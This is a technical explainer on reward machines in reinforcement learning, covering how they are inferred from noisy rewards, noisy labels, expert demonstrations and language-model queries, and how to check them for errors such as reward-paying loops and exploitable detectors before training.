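Neither a method that searches for a predictive machine nor a standard deep-learning agent that received its past states as input reached an optimal policy on any of the five tasks. The predictive-machine method was designed for partly hidden environments, though, and these grids are fully visible. The researchers' claim that the L* method is at worst "88.8% faster" is also misleading. On the only task that JIRP solved, the L* method took 4.0 million steps and JIRP took 4.5 million. That is about 89% as many steps, a saving of about 11%.

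### When the rewards are noisy

Exact inference fails if the same label trace can earn different rewards. For example, if two deliveries with the same trace earn 0.95 and 1.04, no deterministic machine can reproduce both. Even if no trace repeats, the inferred machine may gain extra states just to fit random differences in reward.

A stochastic reward machine attaches a probability distribution to each transition instead of a number. To find an optimal policy, the agent only needs the correct average for each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* therefore replaces the last constraint of the SAT encoding with

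|o(u, σ) − r| ≤ ε

where o(u, σ) is the estimated average reward for label σ in state u, r is a recorded reward, and ε is a known limit on the noise. With ε = 0.1, a single transition with an average of 1 explains both deliveries. When a new run contradicts the machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages, and changes the states and transitions only if that fails.

The noise must not hide real differences between rewards. Suppose one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives one between 0 and 1, so that ε is 0.5. The method can't tell these transitions apart, although their average rewards are 0.15 and 0.5 if all values in each range are equally likely.

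The researchers compared this method with JIRP and with a simpler approach that replays each surprising run several times and averages the rewards. In a mining task, the agent had to find equipment, collect gold or platinum and sell it at a fluctuating price. The new method learned an optimal policy faster than the replay method, which repeated each surprising run 20 times. In a farming task, the agent was so unlikely to repeat a run exactly that the replay method got stuck trying to collect five samples. JIRP tried larger and larger machines and ran out of time on both tasks. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

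### When the labels are noisy

Label errors also make correct runs look contradictory. If the detector misses the coffee, a successful delivery is recorded as a reward for just visiting the office. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Prob-IRM, an extension of ISA that lets the learner ignore some of the examples.

Prob-IRM generates several possible versions of a run by including each proposition at random with its probability. If a successful run contains coffee with probability 0.9 and an office with probability 0.9, about 81% of the versions contain both. Each distinct version becomes an example, with a larger penalty if it came up more often. The learner then minimises the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties of the examples the machine gets wrong. Prob-IRM keeps a belief over machine states during each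 run and learns a new machine when these beliefs match the known outcomes too poorly, so it still needs to know for certain whether each run succeeded.

In 2026, Parac and colleagues tested an extended version on three office tasks and three tasks in which the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a set order. In the main tests, only the detectors for the first required events were noisy, and their detections were correct 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine, except on the task of visiting A, B, C and D when detections were correct 80% of the time, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. ISA did well on five of the six tasks without noise, but much worse with noise. An agent with a recurrent network and no machine failed on all three office tasks.

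When every relevant detector in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one because it was slower to build up a false belief that the task had succeeded, which ends episodes early.

Prob-IRM performs worse on longer tasks. When 80% of detections were correct for all agents, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each required event has an 80% chance of a correct label, only 33% of successful five-event runs have all five labels right. Noise also makes the search take longer. On the four-place task, the search took 0.2% of total training time without noise and an average of 27% when 80% of detections were correct. In the 2024 version, with every detector noisy and only half of the detections correct, the coffee experiments didn't finish within 24 hours.

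Allowing the learner to ignore examples also removes ISA's guarantee that it will settle on a correct machine. Suppose the agent should visit either A or B, the penalties for ignoring the two kinds of successful run add up to 10, and each extra edge carries a penalty of 6. If both kinds are equally common, ignoring one carries a penalty of only 5, so the learner leaves out its edge. When that kind becomes more common, the learner switches to the machine that ignores the other kind, and this can continue for ever. But the switches soon become rare. In the researchers' example, the hundredth would take another 500 million runs.

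### Keeping learned machines small

If the agent must visit every yellow checkpoint in any order and then go to the goal, an ordinary reward machine grows exponentially with the number of checkpoints, as it does with the bridge materials. Two checkpoints require four non-terminal states, and six require 64. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses first-order conditions, which can refer to "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint". With these conditions, two non-terminal states are enough for any number of checkpoints.

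Fewer states and edges make the search much smaller. In the hardest of the three tasks, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, both yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and then the goal. An ordinary machine needs six non-terminal states for this, with up to two edges between a pair of states, so the learner must consider 84 possible edges. The first-order machine needs four states and at most one edge between each pair, so there are only 20 to consider. The FORM learner found the correct machine, while ISA ran out of time. When the agent only had to visit both yellow checkpoints and then the goal, both learners succeeded, but the FORM agent learned its policy faster. In a task where the two machines had the same number of states, the agents did about equally well.

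A first-order machine can also be reused when the number of objects changes. Ardon and colleagues transferred the machine and policies from the map with two yellow checkpoints to maps with four and six, and the agents learned much faster than from scratch. But the agent still has to remember which checkpoints it has visited, so the method adds one yes-or-no variable per checkpoint to the agent's observation. Six checkpoints still give 64 combinations. The labelling function must also identify each object and its colour.

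### An existing reward may be the wrong one

All these methods reproduce a reward that the environment or a supervisor already provides. If the reward code ignores broken decorations, the inferred machine will ignore them too, and more runs won't change that. The machine may help the agent learn faster, and a person reading it may notice that it leaves out the decorations. But the recorded rewards can't show whether the omission was a mistake.

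Membership questions could add new information if a person answered them according to what they want rather than what the existing code does. A question such as "Should the agent earn a reward for coffee, decoration, office?" reminds the person of a rule they might otherwise forget. But few people would answer hundreds of such questions carefully, and L*LM, covered in the next section, asks a language model instead.

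## Inferring a machine from expert demonstrations

Sometimes a task has no written specification or recorded rewards, but an expert can already do it. The expert might be a person who can steer a robot through a few deliveries, or an old controller that works well although nobody remembers how it works. Recordings of the expert contain environment states, actions and usually labels, but not rewards or machine states. They also rarely contain failures, because experts avoid them.

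Inferring a reward machine from demonstrations is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm receives expert demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, and looks for rewards that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Most methods look for a Markovian reward, which can't explain a task that needs memory. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) tested two standard methods in the office gridworld. Both learned to reach location D, but neither learned any of four tasks that depend on history, such as delivering coffee.

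### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Many different rewards explain the same behaviour. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal, and neither does potential-based shaping. Reward machines add another ambiguity, because two machines can differ in how they treat histories that never occur in the expert's environment.

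The demonstrations are all positive examples, so they can't rule out a one-state DFA that accepts every trace. The usual search for the smallest DFA that fits the examples would return this one, whatever the task. In the previous section, the recorded rewards of 0 ruled it out.

An expert's choice of actions can be evidence against a machine that rewards every run equally. Suppose an expert takes the shortest route to the coffee station and then to the office, which is ten steps long, with four possible actions at each step. If every run were equally good, the expert would have no reason to prefer any action, and the probability of this exact walk would be 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. If the task is to deliver coffee and the expert takes the right step 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An algorithm can make this comparison only if it assumes something about how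 experts choose their actions.

### Comparing choices after different histories

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, worked out how much of a machine an observer can recover in this way. They assume that the observer knows the environment's transition probabilities and sees the labels, one proposition per environment state. The expert knows the machine state and maximises the expected value of

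Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + λH(π(· | sₜ, uₜ)))

where the entropy H is larger when the expert spreads its choices more evenly over the actions, and λ sets how much this counts. Exactly one policy maximises this sum. It gives better actions a higher probability, but every action has some chance.

The observer can't see uₜ, so Shehab and colleagues describe the same behaviour in terms of what the observer can see. The *prefix tree policy* gives the expert's action probabilities for each environment state s and each label sequence σ that can lead there:

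π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(u₀, σ))

Here δᵤ*(u₀, σ) is the state that the machine reaches from u₀ after reading the whole of σ.

Shehab and colleagues base their method on a lemma. If the expert's action probabilities in the same environment state s differ after two label sequences, those sequences lead to different machine states. This is because the probabilities depend only on s and the machine state u, so if s is the same, u must differ. They call such a pair of sequences a negative example.

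In the patrol task, for example, the agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid divided into four rooms, A, B, C and D, and occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. It receives a reward of 1 each time it visits the rooms in the order A, B, C, D. Suppose we watch the expert in one cell of room B.

| Labels so far, without repeats | True machine state | The expert heads for |
|---|---|---|
| B | u₀ | A |
| A, B | u₂ | C |
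| A, B, C, B | u₃ | D |

The expert behaves in three different ways in the same cell, so the machine needs at least three states. The machine is never in u₁ in room B, because entering B moves it from u₁ to u₂. Comparing the expert's behavior in room A separates u₁ from u₂ and u₃, and comparing it in room D separates u₁ from u₀.

The lemma doesn't work in reverse. Two histories after which the expert acts identically may still lead to different machine states.

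### Finding the smallest machine that fits

A SAT solver then looks for the smallest machine in which the two label sequences of every negative example end in different states. It uses the same kind of variables as the encoding for recorded rewards (64 of them for the patrol task), but the machine doesn't have to reproduce any rewards. The user can also require that if a label leads into a state, repeating that label leaves the machine there.

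Under the optional rule, AAABC and ABC count as the same history. This suits a patrol, where the time spent in each room doesn't matter, but it would be wrong for a task such as stopping at a junction for exactly one step.

The solution determines the machine's states and edges but not its rewards. To find the rewards, the algorithm forms the product MDP and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to it, requiring each reward to depend only on the machine state and the label.

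An expert could behave as expected for a long time and then do something new, so the observer needs to know how long the histories must be. Shehab and colleagues proved that length |S| · u_max² is always enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The proof cuts out loops, as in the 972-step argument for JIRP in the previous section. If a pair of histories exposes a mistake, removing loops gives a pair within this length that exposes it too.

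For the patrol task, the guarantee requires histories of 16 × 4² = 256 labels, and there are far too many histories of that length to list. Much shorter histories were enough in practice.

| Task | Environment states | Guaranteed length | Length used | Negative examples | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
| Patrol with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
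| Stack three blocks in three arrangements, in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |

In all three tasks the solver recovered the true machine, apart from the numbering of its states. The hallway task needs longer histories because the agent passes through the hallway between rooms, so the shortest route to u₃ has five labels instead of three. Without the rule about repeated labels, the first task had 168,341 negative examples and the solver took 7 seconds. The time needed to prepare the constraints increased even more than the solving time.

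### Policy-equivalent machines

The guarantee is only that the inferred machine is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that an expert who optimised either machine in this environment would have the same prefix tree policy. Machines that give identical rewards on every trace are always policy-equivalent, but so are some machines that a designer would regard as quite different.

In a fourth task, a robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. Success led to a state that gave a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Passing through d gave a reward of 0.2 once and led to a state that gave no further reward. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is about 10 for entering the success state and 0.2 for entering the failure state. But once the robot is in either state, its actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert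 moves at random in both.

Observing the expert's later behaviour cannot separate success from failure here. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four machine states, more than 1,000 machines fitted. With three, the solver found only one machine, apart from differences in state numbering, and it merges the two final states. The edges leading into the merged state can carry the difference in value, so an agent trained on this machine in the same environment would still behave correctly. However, a person reading the machine would not find a separate state for failure.

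### Working from a limited number of recordings

Real recordings don't contain exact action probabilities, so Shehab and colleagues estimate them by counting how often the expert took each action after each history. Two estimates nearly always differ a little by chance, so the algorithm accepts a pair of histories as a negative example only if the difference is too large for chance to explain at a chosen error level. It also replaces the SAT solver with a weighted MAX-SAT solver, which can violate constraints for a penalty, so a few wrong negative examples needn't spoil the result.

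They tested how many recordings this takes on the two stacking tasks, using simulated runs of 20 steps. The table gives the number of machines that still fitted the recordings. Two is the best possible result because the true machine appears once for each numbering of its other two states.

| Recorded runs | Stack in order | Stack in order, avoiding one arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
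| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

On the first task, more data slowly settled the question. On the second, even a thousand times as many runs as in the smallest row would probably leave it partly open, because the expert hardly ever produces the evidence needed. The wrong machine that survived stays in the same state when the forbidden arrangement occurs. To rule it out, an observer would need runs in which the expert enters the forbidden arrangement and later returns to a familiar one, to see whether it then acts differently. A good expert rarely makes this mistake, and afterwards it moves at random, so it rarely comes back. A few runs with deliberate failures might therefore be more informative than another million successful runs.

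The researchers also applied the method to a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to visit three poses. The expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps. Because the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, the researchers divided them into about 17.4 million discrete states.

A more demanding test used 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a maze, each 22 steps long. Limited to two states, the algorithm found a single machine, in which the mouse first seeks the water port and then explores or goes home. This agrees with what biologists had reported about these mice, but the rewards fitted badly. The distance between the policy they imply and the observed one was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy that moves at random. A three-state machine did slightly worse, at 2.71. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero because the mice had never tried most actions in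 most places, and the researchers had to raise these values to 0.05 before they could compute any rewards. The two stages are plausible, but the data are weak evidence of what the mice wanted within each stage.

### Learning the labels and asking for longer histories

The 2025 method takes the labelling function as an input. In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues infer it together with the machine. The lemma still holds if we replace label sequences with sequences of environment states, so negative examples are now pairs of state histories. Extra solver variables assign one symbol to each environment state, and states with the same symbol must have the same effect on the machine. Histories of length |S| · u_max² are again enough.

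There are far more state histories than label histories. On the patrol grid, histories of up to nine states gave 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 GB. Most of them added nothing, so the researchers developed a way to choose useful ones:

1. Solve the problem with short histories, and take a sample of the machines that fit.
2. Look for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same environment state and about which the sampled machines disagree. The best pairs are those where half the machines end in one state after both histories, and half end in two different states.
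3. Find out how the expert would act after each history in the best 250 pairs.
4. If the expert acts differently, add the pair as a negative example, which eliminates every machine that merged the two histories.
5. Solve again, and continue with longer histories until only one machine remains, apart from renaming.

Each question is less efficient than it looks, because the answer is informative only if the expert acts differently after the two histories. If the expert acts the same way after both, the machine states may still differ, so the algorithm can't eliminate the other half of the possibilities.

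The savings were nevertheless large on the patrol task:

| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

With 200 sampled machines, 29 of 30 trials narrowed the candidates to the true machine and its renamings by length 13; with 100, 25 did. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. In a warehouse task, where the robot carried items from one corner to another and had to avoid four cells, the search began with more than 150,000 candidates. With 100 sampled machines, all 15 trials succeeded by length 12, while random selection had made almost no progress by length 20.

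Both grids have 16 cells, and the expert answers each question with exact action probabilities. A human expert can't do that, so someone would have to estimate the probabilities by putting the person in the chosen situation repeatedly and counting what they did.

### Experts who make mistakes

The entropy term allows for some randomness in the expert's choices, but a person may make worse mistakes. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) search for the most probable machine instead of one that satisfies hard constraints. They assume that the expert takes action a with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the expected return after a under the machine being tested. A mistake therefore makes a machine less probable but doesn't rule it out. They set α = 50, which makes an action e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as one whose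 expected return is 0.1 lower.

The prior favours simple machines. Under it, each transition gives no reward with probability 3/4 and leaves the machine in the same state with probability 3/5. The search starts from a random machine, changes some transitions and rewards, and keeps the new machine if it is more probable. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a less probable one, but less often as the search goes on. Topper and colleagues forbid the machine whose rewards are all zero.

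They gave the algorithm recordings of a deliberately noisy expert on three gridworld tasks, then trained an agent on the machine it inferred.

| Task | Recorded runs | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava, and dry off first if wet | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee, avoiding decorations | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| The same, with strong coffee worth 2 and weak coffee worth 1 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

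The agent learned what the expert was trying to do and then did it better than the expert. Copying the expert's actions would have reproduced its mistakes as well. However, the researchers helped the method considerably by supplying the exact number of machine states and the list of possible rewards, and by keeping the best of three searches for each task.

### Habits that look like requirements

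An expert's consistent habits cause a different problem, because the inferred machine can include them as steps in the task. On the map that Saqur and colleagues used, the way to the coffee passes through location D, and every recorded expert went that way. The machine they inferred for delivering coffee and mail had six states instead of four, and its first edge was a visit to D.

This happened because their method, SMIRL, chooses the states that best predict the next label in the recordings, a criterion that comes from work on partly hidden environments. An expert's habit can predict the next label as well as a rule of the task can. The method of Shehab and colleagues would add a state for D only if the expert acted differently in the same cell depending on whether it had visited D. But if every run starts in the same place, there may be no runs without D for comparison, so a designer should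 record demonstrations from varied starting points with either method.

The extra states caused no problems on the original map. After building the machine, SMIRL searches for rewards that make the agent visit each pair of observation and machine state as often as the expert does. Its agents learned all four office tasks that the standard methods had failed to learn, and three of four tasks in which a robot arm had to touch coloured balls. On the fourth, which combined alternatives, an order and a random cancellation signal, SMIRL did worse than the methods without a machine. The correct machine for that task has seven states, and the researchers suspect that their search found a wrong one.

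### Starting from video or from an unfinished machine

Robot demonstrations are often unlabeled video. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, find the propositions by assuming that subgoals appear more often in demonstrations than other situations do. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm finds groups of similar frames. The most typical frame of each group becomes a subgoal, such as "red block in place". Its proposition is true whenever the camera image is close enough to that frame. Each subgoal becomes one machine state, and the edges are the transitions that occur in the recordings.

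In five simulated tasks with two or three blocks, this method always produced the correct machine from one to six demonstrations. Agents trained on these machines generally placed the blocks about as accurately as agents given the true block positions, but earned less reward when stacking three blocks. Sometimes a block was in the right place but the image didn't match closely enough, so the machine stayed in the same state until the episode ended.

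The small number of demonstrations is a little misleading, because a scripted controller rather than a person produced them and the researchers tuned three thresholds separately for each task. The machine also contains only the orders demonstrated. Placing three blocks in any order took six demonstrations to cover every transition. By the same reasoning, four blocks would take at least 12 and five at least 30. Because each subgoal has only one machine state, the method can't represent a task that returns to an earlier subgoal. From a demonstration of A, B, A, C, it would build a machine that also accepts A, C.

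In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person designs the machine, including its conditions, but leaves the reward values to be inferred from demonstrations. A sampler proposes values, and a neural network that learns to tell the expert's runs from the agent's shows which values distinguish the expert's runs. The conditions can refer to the whole run, for example to how many times the agent has opened a door, so these machines can track more history than the symbolic machines of Krug and Neider. The person can also constrain the values, for instance by requiring two of them to add up to zero or less, which can stop an agent from collecting reward by doing and undoing the same thing.

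The example is a grid task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a room, drop the key and pick up an object. The machine has eight blanks to fill with values. With plausible values chosen by hand, agents using an ordinary reward machine had learned nothing after 5 million steps. Adding conditions that count events helped, adjusting two of the values by hand helped more, and the inferred values worked best. This approach suits a designer who knows the stages of a task but not how much to reward each one.

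The methods therefore differ mainly in what somebody has to supply:

| Method | Propositions | States and edges | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues, 2025 | supplied | inferred, up to a maximum size | inferred |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2026 | inferred | inferred, up to a maximum size | left to a separate step |
| Topper and colleagues | supplied | inferred, for a known number of states | inferred from a known list of values |
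| Saqur and colleagues | supplied | inferred, up to a maximum size | inferred |
| Baert and colleagues | inferred from images | inferred | set by a fixed rule |
| Zhou and Li | supplied | supplied | inferred |

### Inferring only success and failure

A designer who only needs to know which runs count as successes can infer a DFA or a formula and add rewards afterwards. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) chooses the most probable specification from a pool of candidates. One reason to prefer specifications to rewards is that they combine predictably. A designer can infer "dry off before recharging" in one environment, add "never enter lava", and require both, whereas adding two reward functions may produce behaviour the designer did not intend.

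Topper and colleagues note that this method has to compare every pair of candidates in the pool, which was feasible for 930 candidates but would take weeks or months for the millions of machines they considered. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) removed a different bottleneck by storing the environment's possible runs compactly, which reduced the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. In 2018, Shah and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for inferring temporal-logic formulas. According to Baert and colleagues, methods of this kind usually require knowing which propositions are true at every step.

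Vazquez-Chanlatte (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, replaced the fixed pool with a search through all DFAs. The search, known as DISS, tries to minimise

U(D, ξ) = −log Pr(ξ | π_D) + λ · size(D)

The first term measures how surprising the demonstration ξ would be from an expert whose task was D, and the second penalises large automata. In the ten-step coffee example, the walk has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁰ under the DFA that accepts everything, which is 20 bits of surprise. Under the coffee DFA, the surprise is about 1.5 bits. If size is also in bits and λ is 1, the coffee DFA scores better as long as its description is less than 18.5 bits longer.

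DISS proposes a DFA, works out how an expert would act under it, and looks for runs that such an expert would probably have preferred to the recorded one. Suppose the current guess is "reach a recharging tile" and the expert walked around lava on the way. The detour would be less surprising if crossing lava and then recharging counted as a failure. DISS adds this sequence as a hypothetical negative example, finds a small DFA that fits all the examples so far, and repeats. Each round runs a program to compute the expert's policy, and Vazquez-Chanlatte names making such programs faster as the most important next step. The tests used only a few propositions.

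### Asking a language model about the gaps

Demonstrations and descriptions tend to omit different things. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combines them by having a language model supply some of the labelled examples for DISS.

In the test, an agent moves on an 8 × 8 grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles, and wind pushes it down a cell with probability 1/32. A user tells the system that the agent should avoid lava and eventually recharge, but forgets to say that an agent that gets wet must dry off before recharging. In one of the two demonstrations, the agent slips and then detours to a drying tile, which would be strange if this third rule didn't exist.

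In each round, the system finds two small DFAs that fit all the examples so far and picks a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. It prompts the language model to judge whether this sequence is a success. The model can reason first, but its response must end with "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the answer is "unsure", the system moves on to another question and relies on the demonstrations to resolve the unanswered one. The result is always a valid DFA that agrees with the examples the user supplied.

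The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which is old by now, and the system could ask it up to 32 questions per round. The results depended on both sources of information:

- Without any questions to the language model, the search never found a DFA that scored as well as the true one in the rounds available. With enough questions it often did, and many runs found exactly the right DFA.
- Even when the description included all three rules, the system still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations.
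- Leaving out the drying rule made little difference, because the demonstrations made up for it.
- Allowing "unsure" clearly helped. Without this option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know and then gave an answer anyway.

The researchers also tried the L* algorithm in place of the search for two competing DFAs, and it never did better. L* queries every transition, including many that make no difference to the task, and each query is another chance for the model to answer wrongly. The model's reasoning was often careless. In one printed exchange, it accepted the sequence "recharge, water" after checking only one of the three rules.

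In exploratory experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues asked a language model to write out a whole DFA, and the result looked almost random. That failure is no longer a good argument for asking a model only small questions, since Parac and Ardon's much newer model usually wrote correct machines. A stronger argument is that a person can forget to state a rule, and no model, however capable, can translate a rule it wasn't given. It might guess the missing rule from common sense, but the guess might be wrong, as with the compulsory junction. The demonstrations can correct such a guess only if the expert met the relevant situation. If the agent had never got wet, the recordings would have shown at most that it steered around the water, not that it had to dry off after getting wet.

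## Checking a machine before training

A reward machine may be malformed, for example with a label that leads to two different states. It may also be well formed but differ from the written specification, or match a specification that doesn't say what the designer wanted. Engineers call a check against the written requirements verification, and a check against what people need validation. Programs can test whether a machine is well formed and do most of the verification, but validation depends on people. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than implementation errors.

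### Checks on the machine alone

A program can test whether every state is reachable by starting at u₀ and following every edge whose condition some label satisfies. If it never reaches a state, the designer has usually given an edge the wrong condition or destination.

The next check is that every label has exactly one outcome in every state. Suppose a designer writes one edge from u₀ for "coffee" and another for "decoration". The label {coffee, decoration} satisfies both, so the designer has to decide which edge applies. With eight propositions, a program can try all 256 labels in each state. With 30 there are over a billion labels, but a SAT solver can search for one that satisfies the conditions of two edges or of none. Many systems stay in the same state by default when a label matches no edge. This default also hides omissions, because a machine passes the check even if its designer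 forgot about decorations.

To find dead ends, the program works backwards from the edges that complete the task and marks every state that can lead to one. Each unmarked state should be a deliberate failure state. Parac and colleagues make this check easy by giving every machine one accepting and one rejecting state, so any other state that can't reach the accepting state is suspicious.

### Finding a missing condition

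If the designer has a reference machine, such as one compiled from a formula, a program can test whether it and the new machine give the same rewards on every trace. The program runs both machines on the same labels, starting from their initial states. For each pair of states they reach, it tries every label, compares the rewards and adds any new pair to a list. It explores shorter traces first, so the first difference it finds gives the shortest distinguishing trace. If it runs out of new pairs without finding a difference, the machines agree on traces of every length. Parac and Ardon's comparison of generated machines with an expert's stopped at traces of 15 labels, but this search needs no length limit.

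Take a coffee machine that omits the decoration condition. It moves from u₀ to u₁ on "coffee" and from u₁ to "done" on "office", with a reward of 1, and otherwise stays where it is. The correct machine has four states, including "done" and "broken", and the faulty one has three, so there are at most 12 pairs. If each label contains at most one proposition, the shortest trace on which the rewards differ has three labels:

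| Labels read | Correct machine | Faulty machine | Latest rewards (correct, faulty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | u₀ | u₀ | – |
| decoration | broken | u₀ | 0, 0 |
| decoration, coffee | broken | u₁ | 0, 0 |
| decoration, coffee, office | broken | done | 0, 1 |

The answer depends on which labels are possible. If an office could also contain a decoration, the two labels {coffee} and {office, decoration} would be enough to expose the fault. If the program also compares when episodes end, the single label {decoration} is enough. In the stretch of grid described at the start, the decoration is on the far side of the coffee station, so the agent would need six steps to break it and still make a delivery.

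Watching a trained agent on that stretch would not reveal the fault, because the shortest delivery takes four steps and never touches the decoration. An agent trained with the same machine would cause damage on a map where the shortest route crosses a decoration.

### Separate properties and recorded runs

Often there is no reference machine. The designer can instead write down a few properties that any correct machine should have and use a model checker to test them. For the coffee task, these might be:

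- The agent never earns a reward after breaking a decoration, or in the same step.
- The agent never earns a reward without having fetched coffee.
- As long as nothing is broken, a delivery is still possible.

To test the first property, the checker adds a two-state automaton that records whether a decoration has broken, then searches the pairs of states for one where a decoration has broken and the machine gives a reward. The faulty machine has only six pairs. The same test would catch the small error in the 2018 drawing of the coffee machine, where the final edge requires only "office", unless the designer had specified that no cell is both an office and a decoration.

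Each property is much shorter than a second machine, so it is easier to get right. But a designer who forgot about decorations when building the machine may forget them again when listing properties, so it helps if somebody else writes the list.

The last check replays recorded runs whose correct rewards are known. The faulty machine gives the right rewards on both runs traced in the first section, the successful one and the failed one that stopped when the agent stepped on the decoration. In the failed run, it gives 0 at every step because the agent never goes on to the office. To expose such a fault, a failed run has to continue past the mistake to the point where a faulty machine would wrongly give a reward.

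### A loop that pays

A machine can pass all these checks and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a machine gives 0.2 each time the agent picks up an object, goes back to its initial state if the agent drops it, and gives 1 for a delivery ten steps after the pick-up. With γ = 0.99, the returns from the first pick-up onwards are

deliver: 0.2 + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.10

pick up and drop for ever: 0.2 · (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10.05

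The best policy never delivers anything. Six pick-ups, which take 11 steps, already earn more than a delivery. Lowering the discount factor doesn't help, because with these numbers the loop has a higher discounted return than the delivery for every γ between 0 and 1.

A program can find such loops with the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, with the signs reversed. It gives every machine state a score of 0 and goes through all the edges repeatedly. Whenever the score of an edge's starting state plus the edge's reward is higher than the score of its end state, the program raises the end state's score to that sum. If a score still rises in the nth round, where n is the number of states, the machine has a loop with a positive total. In the example, the scores keep rising by 0.2 with every pick-up. This test would also have caught the robot-arm machine from ARM-FM that earned 0.20 per grasp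 and release. Creus Castanyer and colleagues leave formal verification of their generated machines to future work.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* estimates the value of each machine state to guide its agents, and such estimates also reveal the problem. In the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues use, once the agent holds the object, dropping it is worth 9.95, compared with 1 for delivering it.

A positive loop can be intentional. The patrol machine gives a reward of 1 for every lap because the task is to keep making laps. The designer therefore has to decide whether each loop represents useful work. Some loops may also be impossible in the environment, for example if the gripper can release an object only at its destination.

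As in the key-and-door machine, a penalty for dropping the object cancels nearly all of the loop's value. With a penalty of 0.2, repeating the loop forever has a value of only about 0.1, so delivering the object is better. Potential-based shaping, covered in the next section, removes the remaining gain.

### When the agent fools the detector

The checks on the automaton all assume that the labels are true. If the coffee detector also responds to a poster of a coffee cup, the agent can produce the trace "coffee, office" without getting any coffee. Neither an equivalence test nor a model checker will detect this error, because the machine correctly gives that trace a reward of 1.

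In an experiment in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), agents learned to do this. The task was the gold-digging one described earlier, in which visiting the depot without gold ends the episode. With perfect labels, every method tested was close to optimal, so the machine was fine. With a noisy gold detector, the agent that treated each reading as independent usually learned to dig in the same square repeatedly, which raised its belief that it had gold. A version that accounted for the fact that a square's contents don't change was much more robust.

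Li and colleagues argue that labelling functions are inevitably noisy in realistic environments, and that this compromises the use of formal languages to specify objectives. A designer can test a labelling function by replaying camera images or other raw observations from runs that a person has labelled. Accuracy on random runs isn't enough, because a trained agent may learn to exploit the function's errors. The designer also needs to check the labels on the trained agent's runs, so this test can't be finished before training.

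### Whether people can read a specification

Someone still has to judge whether the specification is the right one. Researchers often say that formulas and automata are better for this than neural networks because people can read them. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe their generated machines as interpretable and easy to modify. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

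They then ran a test with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic. For each pair, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey it. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would get a third right on average.

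Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were just as confident when wrong as when right. Participants also tended to approve specifications. More often than not, they approved both valid ones and those that allowed a loss, and the second is the worse error in a safety check because it lets faults through.

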